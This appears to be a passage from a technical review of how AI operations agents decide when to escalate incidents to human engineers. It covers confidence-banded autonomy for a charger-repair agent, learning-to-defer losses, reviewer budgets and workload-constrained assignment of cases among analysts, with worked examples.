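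The six engineers interviewed for the study disagreed about the label. Two found it useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful because a high label early in an incident could commit the team to the wrong explanation. Senja and colleagues explain that the label reflects the quality of the evidence, while the sceptics wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right. Several engineers suggested lowering the label when evidence is missing but never raising it above what the evidence supports. In the tests, two of the three outputs with unsupported claims got the lower label, which fits that suggestion. A team could escalate when evidence is missing without treating complete evidence as permission to act.

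### The charging agent's action bands

*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (Cherifi, 2026) describes an agent that repairs public car chargers, for example by restoring a lost connection. The agent scores the proposed action rather than the diagnosis, so in principle it can give a low score to a bad fix for a correctly identified fault.

The score rises with support from technical documents, past success of the same action on similar faults, a close match with known fault patterns, agreement with other models and the absence of words such as "possibly". It falls when the fault is unfamiliar, the component is safety-critical, the wording is uncertain, the documents contradict each other or a recent repair on the same charger failed. Cherifi fitted the weights on 2,000 past actions with known outcomes, using logistic regression, a standard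 method for estimating probabilities. The score is therefore a small, separately trained error predictor that uses several of the other candidate scores as inputs.

One of the inputs, whether a component is safety-critical, is misplaced. It is a reason to raise the threshold, but it should affect the estimated chance of success only if repairs to safety-critical components fail more often.

The score determines what happens next:

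| Score | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Acts and records the action |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | Acts and notifies an operator |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | Recommends an action and waits up to four hours for approval |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | Escalates with the full context |
| Below 0.50 | Leaves the case to a human expert |

The agent acts alone when its score is 0.85 or higher. Under the cost rule from the previous section, this makes sense if a failed action costs about 6.7 times as much as a review. Cherifi proposes choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the failure rate of autonomous actions within a set limit, but doesn't show how this method produces 0.70, 0.85 or 0.90. The 2,000 outcomes determined only the weights in the score, so they don't explain these thresholds either.

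Some actions need human approval however confident the agent is. In one sample record, the agent traces a meter fault to a known software bug with a confidence of 0.89 and recommends a firmware update. That score is high enough for the agent to proceed, but an operator must confirm the update because a failed one can leave the charger unusable.

In a controlled test on 18,000 labelled incidents, the agent diagnosed 87.6% correctly and resolved 78% without human help, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. Cherifi says the results await confirmation in the field. Cherifi founded the company behind the system and ran all the evaluations. The mix of faults was designed for the test rather than taken from an operator's records.

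The paper reports a calibration error of 0.023, meaning that across groups of cases with similar scores, the score differed from the observed success rate by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The published procedure adjusts the scores and then measures the error on the same validation cases, so the reported error may be slightly too low. The average can also hide larger errors at scores near 0.85, where they would affect the decision to act.

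In another test, Cherifi removed the calibration step. The share of incidents resolved without help fell from 78% to 42.8%, while diagnostic accuracy barely changed. Cherifi concludes that calibration makes it possible to trust autonomous action. But calibration divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant, so it can't change their order. If the constant is 0.5, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.94 and a score of 0.70 becomes 0.84. Raising the scores this way has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The test also replaced the combined score with the model's raw probabilities, which might rank cases differently. Cherifi doesn't report how often autonomous actions failed in that version, so the result can't show that the full score is better at spotting errors.

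Cherifi breaks down accuracy only by type of fault, though a breakdown by confidence band would help. Half of the incidents that the agent didn't resolve alone went to a human because of low confidence. Cherifi describes all of these escalations as appropriate but doesn't report how many of the diagnoses were wrong. If most were right, the engineers would spend much of their time confirming good repairs.

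### Predicting errors from the reasoning

An error predictor could also look for signs of poor reasoning in the investigation. Riddell and colleagues catalogue 16 kinds of reasoning failure, including mistakes about the evidence, such as inventing an alert or blaming the component that reports a symptom, and mistakes in the process, such as going in circles or treating an imagined query result as real. They used GPT-5 to check 3,073 investigations for these failures. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 30 and found GPT-5's labels reliable.

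Four failures were the clearest signs of a wrong answer: settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts. When any one of them occurred, accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. An agent that was right 40% of the time without one of these failures would be right at most 22% of the time with it.

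A usable predictor would have to be selective. The average investigation contained about five failures, so escalating every investigation with a flaw would probably send nearly all of them to engineers.

The warning signs also depended on how the agent worked. Among agents that decided each step after seeing the previous result, correct answers were about 1.5 times as likely when the investigation contained excessive speculation or imagined query results. Among agents that planned the whole investigation first, correct answers were less than a quarter as likely with those failures. A predictor trained on one design could therefore mislead a team using the other.

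Riddell and colleagues looked for associations and did not train a predictor. Their judge was also a stronger model than the ones it assessed. A team that already uses the best available model for diagnosis would have no stronger one to check it, and a second copy of that model might accept the same wrong explanation.

### Records from live incidents

Training or testing any of these scores requires reliable records of when the agent was wrong. Even careful raters can miss errors. In the ARGUS study, two raters gave full marks to several outputs that a practising engineer then marked down. Records from live incidents have an advantage because engineers eventually had to find a fix that worked.

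*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent used at Amazon Web Services on 232 incidents over 17 weeks, with eight engineers taking turns on call. The agent consulted the team's runbooks, searched logs and posted a first assessment on each ticket, typically within 36 seconds, but the engineers made the decisions. In the second phase, an added review step compared the first assessment with the eventual resolution and suggested changes to the runbooks.

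The study measured how long tickets stayed open and how the runbooks changed. Engineers praised the tool, but the agent worked on every incident, so there was no comparison group. According to the weekly totals, tickets from automatic alarms took about 4.2 days to resolve on average in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. None of these measures shows whether the agent could recognise its own mistakes.

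The second phase nearly provided that evidence. It covered 155 incidents, and in each the system compared an early assessment with what the engineers eventually did. If the agent had also recorded a confidence score before anyone replied, the researchers could have checked whether low scores went with wrong assessments. At the accuracy of the best run in the benchmark by Bi and colleagues, the agent would have been wrong on about 17 of the 155 incidents, enough for a rough check.

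## Learning to defer: comparing the agent's error with the human's

With a confidence threshold, whether the agent escalates a case depends on how likely the agent is to be right. The threshold can account for human mistakes, but only through an average error rate. Learning to defer instead estimates the human's error for each kind of case, and the agent escalates only if the human would do better by enough to justify the review.

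Suppose an operations agent meets two faults. One is a familiar database fault, which the agent diagnoses correctly 60% of the time and the on-call engineer 95% of the time. The other is an outage at a supplier, which the agent diagnoses correctly 50% of the time and the engineer 52%, because neither can see the supplier's systems. A policy that escalates the cases where the agent is least confident sends the outage to the engineer first. But escalating the outage raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by only two percentage points, while escalating the database fault raises it by 35.

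If a wrong action costs as much as 20 reviews, escalating the database fault prevents expected damage worth 0.35 × 20 = 7 reviews and takes only one. Escalating the outage also takes one review but prevents only 0.4 reviews' worth of damage. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would escalate both. The agent's diagnosis of the outage is no better than a coin toss, but escalating it helps little because the engineer's is hardly better. If waiting for the supplier to recover is safer than acting on either diagnosis, the comparison should include that option too.

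*Predict Responsibly* gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma. The model does badly on tumours without pigment, so it would normally pass those cases to a doctor, but the doctor may be even worse at them. The paper also proves that if the human's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to the older method of rejecting cases at a fixed cost. A confidence threshold therefore works as well as learning to defer if engineers are equally good at every kind of fault.

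### The combined loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write a single loss for the model and the human together. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, include a charge for each case the human receives:

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}] + c · P(r(x) = 1)

Here x is what the agent can see of the case, y is the correct answer, h(x) is the agent's answer and m is the human's. The deferral rule r(x) equals 1 if the case goes to the human and 0 if the agent keeps it. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. So (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} counts the agent's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} counts the human's mistakes on the cases they receive. The last term adds a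 penalty of c for each escalation. If a wrong action is as bad as 20 reviews, c is 1/20, or 0.05.

The table applies this loss to 100 faults, half of them database faults and half supplier outages.

| Cases escalated | Agent's errors | Engineer's errors | Total errors | Total with reviews at 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Outages only | 20 | 24 | 44 | 46.5 |
| Database faults only | 25 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 30 |
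| All | 0 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 31.5 |

Escalating the 50 cases the agent is least confident about, which are the outages, prevents one error. Escalating the 50 database faults prevents 17.5 errors, nearly as many as sending the engineer every case.

Soen and colleagues show that, for a fixed agent, the best rule is to escalate when the agent's expected loss exceeds the human's by at least a threshold c. The next section covers how to set c when reviewers can review only a limited number of cases.

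The human may also know things the agent doesn't. For example, an engineer who can phone the supplier might be right about the outage far more than 52% of the time. But the deferral rule can use only x, the agent's information about the case, to predict whether the engineer's extra information will help.

### Surrogate losses and consistency

Training usually makes many small adjustments to a model's parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The combined loss counts mistakes, so it stays the same until an answer flips, then jumps. Most small adjustments flip no answers, so they give the training procedure almost no information about which direction lowers the loss.

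The difficulty remains even with a better search algorithm. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies the simplest version of the problem, where one straight boundary separates the model's two possible answers and another separates the cases it keeps from those it defers. It proves that, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair of boundaries that does noticeably better than random guessing, even when a perfect pair exists. Without deferral, finding a perfect straight boundary is a routine calculation.

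Researchers therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smoother function that training can minimise and that should lead to the same decisions. *Predict Responsibly* scores the model and the human by the logarithm of the probability each gives to the correct answer, and treats deferral during training as a probability. Mozannar and Sontag extended this loss to tasks with many possible answers and proved that minimising it can lead to the wrong decisions. In their test on images, the model learned never to defer because its loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed constant.

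Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides its probability among the ordinary answers and this extra one, and the loss on each training case is:

−log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

The term −log p(y) rewards the model for putting probability on the correct answer. The other term rewards it for putting probability on deferring, but only in cases where the human was right. If the agent's best answer is right with probability a and the human is right with probability b, training ideally assigns a/(1 + b) to that answer and b/(1 + b) to deferring. These values are 0.31 and 0.49 for the database fault, and 0.33 and 0.34 for the outage. The model would therefore defer both cases, since this version of the loss has no penalty for using the engineer's time.

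The two probabilities share a denominator, so deferring scores at least as high exactly when the human is at least as likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is *consistent*, which means that a model makes the same decisions as the best possible rule for the combined loss if it can represent any function and is trained until it minimises the expected surrogate loss. This result describes ideal training, so it doesn't show how many incidents a team needs in practice. It also assumes that the human's behaviour is fixed.

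The guarantee can also fail for models with limited flexibility. Mozannar and colleagues built an artificial task that a pair of straight boundaries solves perfectly, but none of the surrogates available at the time, even the consistent ones, found a good pair. They proposed a new surrogate that succeeds on this task. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) finds that several later surrogates for choosing among multiple experts inherited the same weakness from the original surrogate.

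### Training together or adding a rule afterwards

Joint training fits the model and the deferral rule at the same time, so the model can specialise. If engineers are excellent at database faults, a small model can be less accurate on those and use its limited capacity for the faults that engineers find hard. Training the model alone first spreads that capacity across all faults.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this on artificial data with simple linear models and a human who was very good at one of two groups of cases. Over 200 trials, their joint method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the model separately and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the human's. The joint method had this advantage only when they trained the model to ignore cases the human got right, and with the standard weighting it did no better.

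The benefit also depended on the amount of data. In an image task where a simulated human knew five of ten categories perfectly and guessed at the rest, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy with 2,000 training images, compared with 62.3% for the separate approach. In a task to detect hateful tweets, where the simulated human was less reliable on one group of tweets, joint training reached 92.9% and the separate approach 92.4%. Joint training seems to help most when the model is simple or examples are scarce.

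Most teams that run an agent built on a large language model rent the model and cannot retrain it. Even a team with its own copy would find retraining expensive, which is why Soen and colleagues study only rules that leave the underlying model unchanged. Such rules are usually the practical choice for operations agents. The team uses past cases to estimate how often the agent and the engineers are each right on each kind of fault, and escalates when the engineers' rate is higher by at least c. It can still imitate joint training by improving the agent's runbooks for the faults that its engineers handle badly.

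A deferral rule learned on top of a model isn't always better than deferring when the model's confidence is low. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) examines small models that pass hard cases to larger ones. Confidence is enough when the larger model's error rate is the same across cases. When that error rate varies, a learned rule can do better, but only if information from the small model helps predict the variation. Otherwise, the learned rule behaves much like the confidence rule. A team could therefore check whether its engineers' mistakes cluster in particular kinds of fault before building a learned rule.

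Soen and colleagues propose a rule that reweights past cases twice, once towards those the model handles well and once towards those the human handles well. It defers a new case that is much more typical of the human's set than of the model's. The rule performed about as well as existing methods and held up better when the researchers corrupted the data. A team could change the share of cases it escalates by moving one cutoff, without retraining the rule, which would be useful if its reviewers have more time on some days than on others.

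### The records a team would need

Learning to defer normally requires knowing, for each past case, what the model could see, what the human decided and what the correct answer was. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes these as the field's standard training data. Mozannar and colleagues insist on keeping the human's decision separate from the correct answer, even when the correct answer also comes from humans. For a chest X-ray, three or more radiologists could agree on the correct answer, and another radiologist who took no part in their discussion could provide the human decision. If one person's answer serves as both, the human appears never to make a mistake, and the deferral rule escalates far too much.

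Incident records tend to introduce this error. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes an engineer who saw a database's active sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed a fault in closing connections. Further investigation showed that a different component had run out of processing power. A ticket that ends with the true cause makes the engineer look right, but an escalation rule has to account for the wrong first diagnosis. According to *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), on-call engineers often update a ticket's details as they investigate. The researchers had to use each ticket's original title and summary to reconstruct what anyone knew at the start.

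Another problem is that when the agent posts its diagnosis first, the ticket doesn't record what the engineer would have concluded alone. This was the case for almost all tickets in the AWS trial that D'Antonio and Xie describe.

The correct answer is often uncertain as well. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on, but add that several conditions can cause an incident together. If the agent blames a new release and the engineer blames a memory limit, both may be right. A closed ticket doesn't prove that a diagnosis was correct either, because a fault can return when the initial response leaves its cause in place, as *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) points out.

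Written reviews after serious incidents are a better source. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined the root causes of high-severity incidents, why monitoring missed them and what delayed the fixes. A review that covers those questions provides the verdict, but it may not record who believed what at the start, and teams seldom write one for a minor fault. Another company's records are rarely available. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) promises to release its code but withholds the full dataset to protect customers' privacy.

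Even complete records may not describe any real person if they combine several people's decisions. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), analysts reviewed the same queue of security alerts, and three of them escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of it. Their agreement was no better than chance. *Predict Responsibly* suggests that a team could pool decisions from many people because people tend to share the same biases. The analysts' results are a reason to test that assumption first. If one engineer is right about a fault 95% of the time and another 25%, the average of 60% is a poor estimate for either of them.

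Teams that ask engineers to approve proposals could record approvals instead of unaided diagnoses. The human term in the loss would then be the chance that a case still ends badly after an engineer has seen the agent's proposal. These records are easier to collect and closer to the engineers' actual work. But they depend on the agent that made the proposals, so they could become outdated when the model changes, while records of unaided diagnoses would remain usable.

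### Learning from few human decisions

A team only needs to know whether the engineer's answer was right, not what it was. Mozannar and Sontag relied on this when they had human answers for 5,000 images but none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when a human would err, then used its predictions as substitute labels for the larger set.

The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, versus 95.1% for one that compared separate confidence estimates. However, the first system sent 48% of images to the human and the second sent only 21%, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better choices about which images to send. The same uncertainty applies to accuracy on the images the model kept, which was 99.2% for the first system and 96.1% for the second.

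New engineers join an on-call rota with no track record. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, build a profile of each expert from a few examples of their decisions. They use the profiles to generate artificial labels for training and then to adapt the deferral rule to experts who weren't in the training data. On three datasets, the results quickly approached those of a system trained with full information. The method relies on new experts resembling those already in the data in some useful way.

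*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of training a deferral rule. Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers likely to include the right one. The paper also describes a method by Nguyen and colleagues for learning to defer when some human answers are missing, which alternates between estimating the missing answers and refitting the model.

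A team can also choose which decisions to ask humans to make. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists a method by Kim and Dán that asks analysts about an alert only when their answer would affect a decision. The method used labels about three times as efficiently, though only in simulation.

Operations teams may do best with a much cruder method. On a sample of incidents, the system could hide the agent's diagnosis until the engineer has written down a first guess, and someone could check both once the cause is known. If engineers are right about 80% of the time, around 60 such cases would give their accuracy to within ten percentage points. Measuring it separately for five kinds of fault would take 300 cases. Collecting those would take 22 weeks at the AWS trial's rate of about 14 incidents a week, even if every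 incident counted and the five kinds were equally common. Hiding the diagnosis also slows the response, so a team would probably do this only on incidents that can wait.

With so few cases, a simple rule is safer than a complex one. Mozannar and colleagues recommend linear models partly because such models need less of the expensive data, and they give an exact method for fitting one on moderately sized datasets. An engineer can also read a linear rule and see why it sent a case to a human.

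### When human skill changes after training

Engineers learn from the incidents they handle. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) observes that an engineer who has seen a type of fault before recognises its symptoms and checks the likely cause directly. The engineer who first blamed the database went straight to the overloaded component on another alert six days later and restarted it. A deferral rule trained on earlier records would overestimate that engineer's error rate. Fatigue also matters, because a rule trained on records from a rested engineer would underestimate how often a tired one makes mistakes.

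In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) let the human's chance of being right vary over time while the model's stays fixed. The best rule is then to defer whenever the human's current chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. Their per-step method learns a separate deferral setting for each position in a sequence of cases, such as the 30th image in a session. Their recurrent method carries information forward from case to case, including whether the human was right on the most recent deferred case with a known outcome. They compared both methods with standard learning to defer, trained on the same data without any information about time.

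Their main test used simulated humans and images of everyday objects. The simulated humans' accuracy over 50 steps followed that of three real annotators. The table shows the combined accuracy of human and model.

| Annotator | Pattern over the session | Standard | Per-step | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Nearly perfect, then a sharp fall | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | Temporary lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
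| 54 | Gradual decline and partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The researchers also replayed the annotators' real answers. The recurrent version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the standard method, although the last gain could be chance. The replay shows that the method can handle real mistakes, which are more common on hard images. But because each annotator's 200 answers had also set the accuracy pattern used in training, the replay can't show whether that person's accuracy would drift in the same way in another session.

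Large declines were also rare. 18 of the 2,571 annotators lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session, and the researchers chose their three annotators from those 18. Annotator 454, who produced the biggest gain, had failed four of ten attention checks.

In the medical test, a simulated radiologist read chest X-rays over a working week. The daily pattern came from a study of tiredness in trainee radiologists, and the range of accuracy came from real radiologists. At this realistic scale, the drift was too small to change which cases the system should defer. Mou and colleagues therefore amplified it until the radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and describe the result as a stress test. The system's score for ranking X-rays with a condition above those without it then rose from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In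 a third test, which used abusive tweets and invented patterns of decline, tiredness and practice, the recurrent version gained 0.9 to 1.4 points.

Drift matters only if it changes the decision to defer. If the engineer's accuracy in the database example fell from 95% to 70%, it would still be ten points higher than the agent's, enough to justify a review at c = 0.05. At 62%, the lead would be only two points, too small to justify one. Tracking drift is therefore most useful for faults where the agent and the engineer are already close in accuracy.

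In the earlier tests, the simulated human drifted at test time just as in training, so the recurrent version's performance depended mostly on the schedule it had learned. Hiding all feedback about the human's mistakes lowered its performance by at most 0.36 points. The researchers then changed the human's behaviour without retraining. When the human's accuracy dropped by an extra 15 points for five steps, the recurrent version's advantage during the drop fell from 2.15 to 0.74 points for annotator 1004 and from 0.90 to 0.15 for annotator 54. Feedback helped more here, but by less than 0.6 points.

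They also made the sessions ten steps longer than any in training. The per-step version, which kept its last setting for the extra steps, beat the standard method in every variation. The recurrent version did very well for annotator 454 but fell up to 1.6 points behind the standard method for annotator 54. For a team that expects its engineers to change unpredictably, these results favour a simple rule and regular retraining.

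In all these simulations, the human's accuracy depends on the time and not on how many cases the system sends, so the simulations can't show whether escalating less would help reviewers stay accurate. A later section covers policies that model the effect of workload.

The system also gets evidence of the human's accuracy only from the cases it defers. If an engineer handles database faults badly for a week and the rule stops sending them to her, the team won't find out whether she has improved. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. In operations, each check would use some of the reviewer budget on a case the rule would otherwise leave to the agent.

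## Escalation within a fixed reviewer budget

The form of learning to defer described in the previous section applies a fixed penalty to each escalation, so the number of escalations depends on which cases arrive. With a reviewer budget, the team instead fixes the number of reviews, and the penalty has to rise or fall until the number of escalations fits within it.

### Two reviews for five cases

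Suppose five faults are open and the on-call engineer has time to decide two of them. The table gives the agent's and the engineer's chances of getting each fault wrong.

| Case | Agent's chance of error | Engineer's chance of error | Expected errors prevented by escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
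| E | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If the agent keeps all five, the expected number of errors is 1.45. Escalating A and B, where the agent is least confident, leaves 0.48 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 1.13. Escalating B and C takes the same amount of the engineer's time but leaves 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.90. Escalating B alone would leave 1.15, so under the confidence ranking, the review of A reduces expected errors by only 0.02.

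Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that ranking by the difference is the best policy in general. Their Theorem 3 takes any fixed model and lets humans decide at most a share b of cases. The total expected loss is lowest if a case goes to a human when

d(x) = E[ℓ(m(x), y)] − E[ℓ(h, y)] > t

As before, x is the information about the case and y is the correct answer, but m(x) is now the model's answer and h is the human's. The function ℓ gives the loss from an answer, and E averages over what is still uncertain once x is known. So d(x) is the model's expected loss minus the human's, and t is a cutoff that depends on b.

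Reviewing the cases with the largest d(x) minimizes the total loss, because each case moved from the agent to the engineer uses one review and lowers the loss by d(x). If a policy reviews A but not C, reviewing C instead keeps the workload the same and prevents 0.23 more errors on average. The same kind of swap improves any policy that skips a case with a larger d(x) than one it reviews.

The cutoff t is the value of τ ≥ 0 that minimises τ·b + E[max(d(x) − τ, 0)]. As τ rises, the first term grows at rate b and the second shrinks at a rate equal to the share of cases with d(x) above τ. The two rates are equal when that share is b. In the example, b is 2/5, and any cutoff from 0.05 to just under 0.25 selects B and C.

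### The price of a review

The cutoff can be read as the smallest expected benefit that justifies using a review. A team that gained a third review would use it on D and prevent 0.05 errors, while a team that lost its second would give up the 0.25 it gained on C. With hundreds of cases, those two figures are nearly equal, so the cutoff is effectively a single number. It rises when more cases need an engineer and the number of reviews stays the same.

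A manager can use the price to decide whether to pay for more engineer time. If a wrong action costs as much as 20 reviews, a third review in the example prevents damage worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 review, so it only breaks even. If the next case had been like C, the third review would have been worth five times its cost.

The cutoff never falls below zero, so the team doesn't have to use the whole budget b. If the engineer were more likely than the agent to get case A wrong, the best policy would leave A with the agent even with five reviews available. The theorem also assigns no cost to reviews within the budget. If each review has a cost c, the policy should escalate a case only when the difference exceeds both c and the cutoff set by the budget. The budget cutoff is the higher of the two only on busy days.

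Because the theorem allows any loss function, the loss can reflect how much harm each wrong action would do. A team can also measure its budget in minutes and rank cases by benefit per minute. If B takes 30 minutes to review and C takes 10, reviewing B prevents 0.01 errors per minute and reviewing C prevents 0.025, so C should come first. This ranking can leave a few minutes unused at the end of a shift, because a partly finished review has no benefit.

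Estimating the engineer's loss is harder when several people share the rota. Okati and colleagues show that, for squared errors, a policy must use the average loss of the people who might take the case, not the loss of their average answer. Suppose a service needs 6 GB of memory, and one engineer would give it 4 GB and another 8 GB. Their average answer is correct, but either engineer would be off by 2 GB.

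A team sorting past cases can look up the correct answer and the human's decision. It has neither for a new case, so Okati and colleagues fit a second model that approximates the ideal rule. The theorem doesn't cover the second model's mistakes, which can increase the number of errors. If the team wrongly believed that the engineer's chance of error on A was 0.10, it would escalate A and B and make the same 1.13 errors as the confidence ranking.

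The theorem also assumes that the engineer's chance of error on a case doesn't depend on how many other cases they get. It therefore shows how to best use a given number of reviews, but not whether engineers make fewer errors per case when they get fewer cases.

### An average rate, a total allowance or a cap per shift

Okati and colleagues limit the average share of cases that humans decide. A team could also set a total number of reviews for a longer period, or cap the number in each shift. Suppose a service has 100 incidents on an ordinary day and one shift a day. All three budgets below allow about 300 reviews in an ordinary month, but they allow different numbers on a day with 400 incidents.

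| Budget | Ordinary day | Day with 400 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases on average | About 10 reviews | About 40 |
| 300 reviews a month | Any number while the allowance lasts | Any number while the allowance lasts |
| 10 reviews per shift | At most 10 | At most 10 |

Even the figure of 40 depends on someone recalculating the cutoff for the bad day's cases. A cutoff set on ordinary days is another fixed threshold, and far more than 40 cases could exceed it.

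A monthly allowance suits work that people can move between days, such as hours bought from a contractor. It lets the team use many reviews during an outage, but it doesn't stop one engineer from getting 60 cases in a night. A cap per shift prevents that, but unused reviews from a quiet shift are lost, because an engineer who had a free Monday can't do Tuesday's reviews in advance.

In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), the "budget" covers the cost of consulting experts while training the deferral rule, not reviewers' workload afterwards.

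### Sharing a batch among several people

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that enforces a separate cap on each person's workload in each period. It was designed for fraud alerts at a bank, where analysts and a classifier accept or reject applications for new accounts.

DeCCaF learns from past applications, each with the correct answer and one analyst's decision. One model estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent. Another uses the application and an analyst's identity to estimate the probability that this analyst will judge it correctly. Using one model for the whole team helps when each analyst has too few records to train a separate one.

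The training weights reflect the cost of each type of mistake. In the main setting, missing a fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as rejecting a legitimate customer, so fraudulent applications get a weight of 1 and legitimate ones a weight of 0.057. An analyst who often misses fraud therefore scores worse than one who makes the same number of mistakes by rejecting legitimate customers.

The system then divides the cases into batches, such as one for each working day. A capacity matrix has a row for each batch and a column for each analyst, and each entry is the number of cases the analyst can take from that batch. If Ana can take six cases on Monday and is away on Tuesday, her entries are 6 and 0. The team fills in the matrix when it runs the system, so a change in the rota doesn't require retraining.

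Finally, a solver assigns every case in the batch to one analyst or to the classifier, looking for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions within the matrix's limits. (The printed formula minimizes this total, but the text makes clear that it should be maximized.) Proving that an assignment is the best one can take very long, so the solver has a time limit. On the machine used, running it for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

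Assigning the whole batch together matters because the best person for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana is right about a database fault 95% of the time and a network fault 90% of the time, while Ben's figures are 90% and 40%. Each has time for only one case. If the database fault comes up first and goes to Ana, Ben gets the network fault, and they make 1.35 correct decisions on average. Giving Ben the database fault and Ana the network fault raises that to 1.80.

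In the published version, the solver adds up the probabilities without accounting for how much is at stake in each case, a weakness that would matter in operations. In the main setting, an application with even odds of being fraudulent has about eight times as much at stake as one with a 1% chance, but a ten-point improvement counts the same for both. An operations team could correct this by multiplying each probability by the loss from getting that case wrong. Otherwise, the solver might assign the best engineer to preventing a needless restart and send a riskier change to someone else.

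Alves and colleagues also argue against joint training when staffing varies. If half the team is away, the model has to decide cases it learned to leave to humans.

### How DeCCaF performed

The tests used a public set of one million synthetic applications modelled on real ones, and 1.1% of the synthetic applications were fraudulent. One model raised alerts, and DeCCaF divided them among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the application's details and could also depend on the alert model's score. The researchers tried two alert rates and three cost ratios, with 25 variations of each combination.

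The table shows the average weighted total of mistakes per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counting as 1. Random assignment gives each case to anyone with capacity left. The greedy method gives it to the person with capacity left who has the highest estimated chance of being right.

| Alert model's false-positive rate | Cost of a missed fraud, in false alarms | Classifier alone | Random | Greedy | DeCCaF |
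|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF's costs were about 6% to 15% lower than the greedy method's. In the top row, though, it beat the greedy method in only 52% of variations and random assignment in 56%, which could easily be due to chance. In that row, the model of the analysts had ranked their chances of being right slightly less accurately than random guessing would.

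Random assignment, the greedy method and DeCCaF all worked under the same capacity limits, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But DeCCaF differed from the greedy method in two ways. It used a shared model instead of a separate one for each analyst, and it assigned the batch together. We can't tell from the results how much of its advantage came from each.

The tests provide little evidence about how well deferral works when reviewers are scarce. The classifier and each analyst handled about a tenth of the alerts, so humans decided about 90% of them. An operations team would usually want the opposite proportions. The analysts' accuracy also didn't depend on how many cases they received, and no version used a fixed confidence threshold.

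### When a simple ranking does better

An earlier dataset from the same group, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), gave a less favourable result. It simulated 50 fraud analysts on the same kind of bank data and varied how many cases they could take, how many were absent and whether the limits applied to batches of 250 or 5,000 applications.

The study compared three ways to use the analysts. The simplest rejected the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next highest to analysts at random until they had no capacity left, and accepted the rest. The other two estimated each analyst's chance of error. One assigned cases greedily, and the other used linear programming to find the best assignment for the whole batch.

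With the full mix of analysts, the simple method had the lowest loss in all 16 settings. Its loss ranged from 746 to 768, compared with 765 to 789 for linear programming, 773 to 790 for the greedy method and 918 for the model alone. The authors suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate the analysts' errors well. Linear programming did best when every analyst followed the fraud score closely, relied on only a few details or was biased against older customers, perhaps because such analysts are easier to predict.

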